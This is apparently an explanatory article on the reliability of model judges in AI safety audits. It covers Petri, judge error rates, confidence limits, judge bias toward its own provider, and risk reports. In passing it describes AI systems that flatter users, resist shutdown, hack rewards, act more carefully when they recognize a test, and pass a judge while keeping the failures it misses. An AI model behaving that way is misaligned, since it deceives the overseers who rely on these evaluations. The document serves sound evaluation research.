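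Good evidence for one step in the argument doesn't make up for a failure at another. For example, an Eρ² of 0.95 supports generalization, but the safety claim still fails if the judge can't recognize dangerous help.

### How Petri grades audits

Petri, an open-source tool that Anthropic released in October 2025, produces evidence of this kind. Petri's *Overview* describes three models: an auditor, a target and a judge. The auditor invents a scenario from a short instruction and talks to the target, which is the system under test. The judge then grades the transcript on dimensions such as deceiving the user, sycophancy and inappropriate self-preservation. According to Meridian Labs' *Petri Concepts*, the judge scores each dimension from 1 to 10 and gives a written justification that cites numbered messages. The judge receives the whole list of dimensions with the transcript, so the halo effect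 is as much of a concern here as it is with research reports.

Meridian Labs' *Interpreting Results* recommends relying on differences between runs rather than on absolute scores. It also tells users to first check whether the audit worked, using separate scores for auditor failure, repetitive loops, realism and the target's awareness of the test. A target can get a reassuring score because the auditor never created a coherent scenario.

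*When No Benchmark Exists* (Gautam, Schwall and colleagues, 2026) tested Petri's scores on Norwegian safety scenarios by comparing ordinary models with versions of the same models whose refusals had been disabled. Petri's "concerning" score separated the two groups almost perfectly. The score varied mainly with the target, not the auditor or judge, and its average was stable after ten reruns.

These results support generalization across reruns, but the contrast was easy to detect because a model without refusals fails often. The safety claim concerns a system that fails rarely. Gautam and colleagues also aimed only to show that at least one of Petri's 38 dimensions works. About a third of the dimensions held most of the information for comparing models, and these formed a few clusters, so the 38 scores contain far fewer than 38 separate findings.

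The auditor can matter more than the judge. In tests of SimpleAudit, Gautam and colleagues' tool, a very strong auditor drove even the safer models to low scores and hid the differences between them. The choice of requests could have the same effect in a test of research reports.

*Audit tools of the trade* (2026) measured agreement between three judges on transcripts of automated audits and reported a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.63 for harmful compliance, 0.69 for reward hacking (gaming a task's success measure) and 0.75 for sycophancy. MiniMax M2.5 accounts for most of the disagreement. Its rank correlations with GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 were only 0.60 to 0.73, while those two had correlations of 0.88 to 0.92 with each other. The figures don't show which judge was right, and Gautam and colleagues didn't compare Petri's scores with human scores.

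### Average reliability and rare failures

A judge can be reliable on average and still miss every dangerous report. Suppose it rates the safety of 1,000 reports from 0 to 10. For the 990 acceptable reports, the correct scores average 8 with a variance of 1.0, and the judge adds random error with a variance of 0.1. The other 10 reports contain dangerous help and should score 2, but the judge scores them as if they were acceptable.

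The judge's reliability is 1.0/1.1 = 0.91. Its correlation with the correct scores is 0.81, well above the 0.70 that Williamson and colleagues recommended as a minimum for automated essay scoring. If the verdicts were yes-or-no, a judge that passed every report would be perfectly consistent and right 99% of the time.

Gautam and colleagues measured how often smaller judges gave a "low" or "pass" rating to cases that GPT-5 had rated critical or high. The smallest judge, with 4 billion parameters, did so 44% of the time. Judges with 35 and 122 billion parameters did so about 10% of the time, and GPT-5 did so 4% of the time when it graded the cases again. Because the reference ratings came from GPT-5, these rates don't include serious cases that GPT-5 also missed.

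An average score can hide serious failures too. With 36 equally weighted scenarios, a system that handles 35 perfectly and fails one as badly as possible gets 97 out of 100. SimpleAudit therefore reports the share of critical failures separately.

### Correcting for known error rates

Two rates matter for a safety claim. Sensitivity is the share of dangerous reports that the judge flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of acceptable reports that it flags. Suppose 10 of 1,000 reports are dangerous and the rest are acceptable. A judge with a sensitivity of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 5% would flag, on average, 9 dangerous reports and about 50 acceptable ones.

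| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Acceptable | 49.5 | 940.5 | 990 |
| Total | 58.5 | 941.5 | 1,000 |

The judge flags about 59 reports, of which only 9 are dangerous. The share of flagged reports, 5.9%, is almost six times the real failure rate.

The epidemiologists Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published a correction for this problem in 1978, for medical screening tests:

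estimated rate = (share flagged − false-alarm rate) / (sensitivity − false-alarm rate)

Here it gives (0.0585 − 0.05)/(0.90 − 0.05) = 0.01, the correct 1%. But when failures are rare, the result depends heavily on the assumed false-alarm rate. If the team assumes 4% instead of 5%, the estimate becomes 2.2%, and if it assumes 6%, the estimate falls slightly below zero. Measuring a 5% false-alarm rate to within one percentage point requires expert verdicts on about 1,800 acceptable reports.

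Experts can save time by reading only the flagged reports. If they confirm that 9 are dangerous, the estimated rate is 9/(1,000 × 0.90) = 1%, and the calculation no longer requires the false-alarm rate. At the 1.5 hours per report that Han and colleagues measured, reading the 59 flagged reports takes about 88 hours, while reading all 1,000 would take 1,500.

### When the judge flags nothing

A system may still produce failures even if the judge finds none in a sample. If a perfect judge flags none of 300 reports, the upper 95% confidence limit on the failure rate is about 1%, because a sample of that size would contain no failures about 5% of the time at that rate. The usual shortcut for estimating this limit is to divide 3 by the number of reports.

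If the judge's sensitivity is 60%, the limit rises to 1%/0.60, or about 1.7%. The sensitivity is also an estimate. If it comes from the judge catching 12 of 20 dangerous reports, its 95% interval is 36% to 81%, and at 36% the limit would be about 2.8%.

If a judge flags none of 300 acceptable reports, its false-alarm rate must be much lower than 5%, because at that rate it should have flagged about 15. If its developers lowered the rate by raising the threshold for flagging, they also lowered its sensitivity.

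If the judge flags 60% of dangerous reports, showing that fewer than 1 in 1,000 reports are dangerous would take 5,000 reports with no flags. Grading them would cost about $650 at 13 cents each, and writing them would probably cost much more. The calculation treats each report as an independent trial. If the 5,000 reports cover only 50 topics, failures may cluster by topic, which would make the true upper limit on the rate of dangerous reports higher than 1 in 1,000.

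### Measuring what a judge misses

To estimate sensitivity, a team needs dangerous reports, which a fairly safe system seldom writes. *Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool from the research organization RAND that creates test cases by editing existing material. One test rewrites a response so that the correct verdict changes. Others change only the wording, length or layout, which should leave the verdict the same. For transcripts of AI agents, the tool edits messages to introduce or remove a violation, and a person can review every edit.

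Dev and colleagues tested four judges on transcripts from AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful tasks for agents. Sixteen transcripts had an inserted violation, and the tool had edited another 16 to comply.

| Judge | Violations missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2 of 16 | 1 of 16 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 2 of 16 | 1 of 16 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2 of 16 | 4 of 16 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 of 16 | 1 of 16 |

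The best panel of three judges had the same error rates as GPT-4o alone. The sample is too small to rank the judges, since 5 misses in 16 are compatible with a true miss rate from 11% to 59%, and 1 false alarm in 16 is compatible with a true false-alarm rate from under 1% to 30%. These estimates are also far too imprecise to use in the correction above.

On single responses, the tests used about ten items per benchmark. When an edit reversed the correct verdict on FORTRESS, a benchmark about national security and public safety, the judges gave the new correct verdict only 50% of the time on average. Dev and colleagues also conclude that layout changes disrupt judges more than paraphrasing does, but this is doubtful for the student essays they tested. The judges' scores were as expected for only 38% of unchanged copies and for 35% to 53% of essays with a changed layout, so the layout can't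 explain most of the mismatches.

Error rates measured on one kind of text may also not hold for another. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, Schwinn and colleagues (2026) collected human labels for 6,642 responses to harmful requests, many of them written to get past a model's safeguards. Four older safety classifiers did only slightly better than chance on average, although earlier tests had shown close agreement with people. Accuracy varied with the model that wrote the response, the topic and how the request was made.

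The near-chance result probably exaggerates how badly these classifiers would do on ordinary responses. Another judge had already flagged every response in the sample as harmful, so the obvious refusals, which are easy to classify, were mostly missing. For the same reason, the study can't show how many harmful responses that judge missed.

A sensitivity measured on short answers shouldn't go into the formula for research reports. In a long report, the dangerous help may be one paragraph among 10,000 tokens, and the judges in Alharbi's study missed most of the errors planted in full-length papers. In a better test, experts would insert passages that violate the safety policy into otherwise acceptable reports, varying where the passages appear and how subtle they are. The team would have to store these reports securely.

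### Which definition of danger the judge applies

A judge's verdicts support a safety claim only if the judge applies the team's definition of dangerous help. One team may allow general explanations but not usable instructions, while another may forbid both. In *Safety Is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026) gave 13 judges the same texts under different safety policies and counted how many verdicts changed. The judges mostly applied the idea of safety they had learned in training, even when the prompt stated a different one.

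The judges made better use of factual background. On 194 English requests involving recent slang or events, a short explanation of the unfamiliar term raised the average F1 score by 0.06. A team can run both tests on research reports by grading the same reports under a strict and a lenient policy to check that the right verdicts change, and by adding background for topics newer than the judge's training data.

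Judges are also less consistent on some kinds of harm than on others. In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026) had six judges assess responses to 300 requests about regulated advice and automated decisions, and to 56 about violence, crime and similar subjects. The judges used six criteria, including safety, helpfulness and adequate warnings. The researchers translated everything from English into five other languages and checked whether each judge's verdicts stayed the same. The table shows the results for the safety criterion.

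| Judge | Advice and decisions: same verdict | Alpha | Violence and crime: same verdict | Alpha |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 87% | 0.46 | 95% | 0.80 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 100% | undefined | 85% | 0.50 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 80% | 0.58 | 94% | 0.76 |
| Command-A | 99% | 0.09 | 95% | 0.37 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 98% | 0.51 | 97% | 0.79 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 99% | 0.29 | 95% | 0.75 |

Command-A's verdicts on advice have 99% agreement but an alpha of only 0.09, because nearly all of them were the same and the few exceptions fell on different responses in different languages. Alpha can be unstable when one verdict is so common, but a safety claim depends on those exceptions. Translation errors may explain some of the changes between languages.

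Claude Haiku 4.5 rated most of the advice unsafe, on the grounds that a language model shouldn't give advice in regulated fields. Its disagreement with the other judges is about policy, so a majority vote cannot settle it. The study has no human labels, so it doesn't show which verdicts were more accurate.

### Judges from the system's own provider

A judge may be more lenient with a model from its own provider. *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (Afrasyab, 2026) tested four models on 50 medical conversations, with the second half of the user's last message deleted. A safe answer had to acknowledge the gap, express suitable uncertainty or ask for the missing details. The same four models then graded all the answers.

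| System | Unsafe answers, GPT-5.5 as judge | Unsafe answers, judges from the three other providers |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 6% | 8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 14% | 30% |
| Grok 4.3 | 16% | 21% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 28% | 33% |

GPT-5.5 appears second safest when it grades itself and third when the other judges grade it. Part of the gap between its own scores and theirs arises because GPT-5.5 was the most lenient judge overall. After Afrasyab adjusted for this leniency, a gap of about 10 percentage points remained, with a confidence interval that included zero.

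Across all four providers, judges' tendency to favor their own provider's system had a p-value of 0.04. That is the lowest value the test could produce, because there are only 24 ways to pair four judges with four systems. With one model per provider, the study can't separate a preference for the judge's own provider from a preference for a familiar style. The evidence is suggestive, but it is an easy precaution to avoid using a model from the system's own provider as the only judge.

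All the judges were also more lenient than the stricter of two independent clinicians, who labeled 50 of the answers. The judges accepted 66% to 84% of the answers, while the clinicians accepted 52% and 70%. GPT-5.5 flagged 7 of the 24 answers that the stricter clinician considered unsafe, a sensitivity of 29%, and 6 of the 15 that the more lenient clinician considered unsafe, or 40%. With a sensitivity of 29%, the upper limit for 300 reports without a flag would be 3.4%.

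Dangerous instructions are easier to recognize than overconfidence, so sensitivity to dangerous help could be higher. The deletions also cut off 24 of the 33 prompts behind these answers mid-word and left 14 of them answerable, so some of the disputed answers may have been reasonable.

### When the score becomes a target

Scores become weaker evidence once a team uses them to improve the system. Suppose 2% of a system's reports are dangerous in a way the judge always catches, and 0.5% are dangerous in a way it always misses. The judge's sensitivity is 2/2.5 = 80%. The team then trains the system until the judge no longer flags anything.

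The training removes the failures that the judge can detect, which occur in 2% of reports, and leaves the ones it misses, which occur in 0.5%. If the judge then flags none of 3,000 new reports, the formula with the old sensitivity gives an upper limit of about 0.12% on the failure rate. The real rate is still 0.5%, about four times that limit. The formula gives the wrong limit because the judge's sensitivity to the remaining failures is zero.

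Selection has a similar effect without any training. If an agent writes 20 drafts and the judge picks the safest-looking one, that draft is more likely than an average draft to contain something the judge overrates. Schwinn and colleagues describe the reverse case, where researchers search for harmful responses and keep those that a judge rates as harmful. Some of the responses they kept were not harmful, so the models looked less safe than they were.

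A team can limit the problem by keeping one judge and one set of expert-labeled reports out of development. That judge should come from a different provider, because similar models miss similar things. After training, the team has to remeasure sensitivity on reports from the new system.

### From the test to real use

Even an error-free judge can grade only the reports it receives. *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (2026) argues that tests of a model don't establish how it will behave as part of a product. Trained coders checked 11 benchmarks for eight aspects of interaction with users, and none covered support for verifying the output. This gap could matter for research reports, because a user might follow a harmful recommendation if its sources are hard to check.

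A system may also behave more carefully when it recognizes a test. If it recognizes half of 300 test requests and is always careful on those, only 150 reports show its ordinary behavior. If the judge has 60% sensitivity and flags no reports, the upper limit for ordinary use rises from 1.7% to 3.3%.

Petri's judge can score signs that a system is aware of being tested. A low score is only somewhat reassuring, because a system may recognize a test without mentioning it. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) describes work on making Petri's audits more realistic. The researchers measured how often targets said they were in a test. They also removed the auditor's ability to rewind a conversation and try again, partly because they trusted the awareness scores more when a transcript had only one branch.

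For research agents, a team can mix the sensitive test requests into anonymized requests from real users and run the agent with the same tools and system prompt as the released product. It can then compare the share of flagged reports before and after release. If the judge flags a much larger share after release, the test probably didn't represent real use.

### Using disagreement to call in experts

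Model judges are easiest to justify when there are too many reports for experts to read. At 1.5 hours per report, experts would need 7,500 hours to read 5,000 reports. A judge can grade all of them, and a team can repeat the same test for every new version of the system. The team can also use another judge to regrade stored reports or audit transcripts. Petri allows this without rerunning the audit.

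*Evaluating Metrics for Safety with LLM-as-Judges* (Clegg, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) proposes sending a case to a person when model evaluators disagree. Its example is a risk assessment before surgery. One model plays the anesthetist and writes a summary of the patient's risks, other models play specialists and write their own, and a judge scores how well the summaries match.

The total score combines coverage of risks (30%), critical items (30%), correctness (20%), priorities (10%) and recommended actions (10%). If the anesthetist's summary omits a critical item, the judge can give it at most 0.40 for critical items, but an otherwise perfect summary would still total 82 out of 100, a "medium" grade. Clegg and colleagues therefore cap the total for such summaries at 69 and send the case to a person. A team that grades research reports could use the same rule, so that good writing never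 compensates for a dangerous passage.

The system can still fail if every model misses the same risk. For example, patients who once took the cancer drug bleomycin can suffer fatal lung damage from the high oxygen levels used in anesthesia. If neither the anesthetist model nor the specialist models find the drug in the patient's record, their summaries agree and nobody reviews the case. Clegg and colleagues also warn that the judge may not calculate a score the way its explanation describes, and recommend doing the arithmetic in ordinary software. They present no error rates, so their example doesn't show that the design works.

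Afrasyab's results give an idea of how many unsafe answers this kind of review would miss. The four judges split on 13 of the 50 answers, so a clinician would have needed to review only those. But the judges unanimously accepted 31 answers, and the stricter clinician considered 8 of them unsafe. Those 8 are a third of all the answers this clinician rejected.

Disagreement still helps identify borderline cases, as it did for Messing's safety labels. A team should also send experts a random sample of the reports that every judge passed. If the experts read 100 and find nothing dangerous, the upper limit on the rate of dangerous reports in that group is about 3%. Calculating this limit requires no assumption about the judges' sensitivity.

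### Model-graded evidence in a published risk report

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) shows where such evidence can fit in a larger argument. It argues that unknown, severe and pervasive misalignment is unlikely in the company's models, based on four kinds of evidence: experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately adversarial training, the training that the current models received, and the company's alignment assessment. Anthropic's published assessments of earlier models have included automated audits with model-graded transcripts. One limitation the report lists is that models may recognize tests more often than Anthropic believes.

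Using several arguments protects the conclusion if one of them is flawed, but only if the others don't share the flaw. If confidence in earlier models also came from tests those models could recognize, the two arguments could be wrong for the same reason.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, assessed this argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers thought the risk was probably low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, but they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and described their review as relatively lightweight. The review is therefore an outside opinion on the argument, not an independent measurement of any judge's error rates.

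### Comparison, screening and assurance

Judge scores are best suited to comparing systems, because a judge's severity cancels out if it is equally severe with both. Gautam and colleagues compared Borealis and Gemma 3, two models that a Norwegian public agency might use, on 36 scenarios. At 27 billion parameters, Borealis scored 6 points higher overall and had a lower rate of critical failures (15.3% compared with 22.8%). But on language-related scenarios, its rate was 3.8 percentage points higher than Gemma's. An agency that cared most about those scenarios might reasonably choose Gemma, so a comparison should report critical failures by category as well as the average.

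A judge can also screen reports before experts read them, even if most of its flags are false alarms. In the earlier example, experts who read the 59 flagged reports would find 9 of the 10 dangerous ones. A team that hasn't measured the judge's sensitivity can't say how much risk the screening removes.

The 300 reports without a flag support the claim, with 95% confidence, that fewer than 1.7% of reports on similar requests are dangerous. This assumes that the judge catches 60% of dangerous reports and that the system behaves in the test as it does in use. The scores cannot show that the system never gives dangerous help. If it writes 100,000 reports a month, a 1.7% limit would still allow 1,700 dangerous ones. If that is too many, the team needs evidence that doesn't depend on the judge, such as expert tests of whether the system can provide dangerous help at all.
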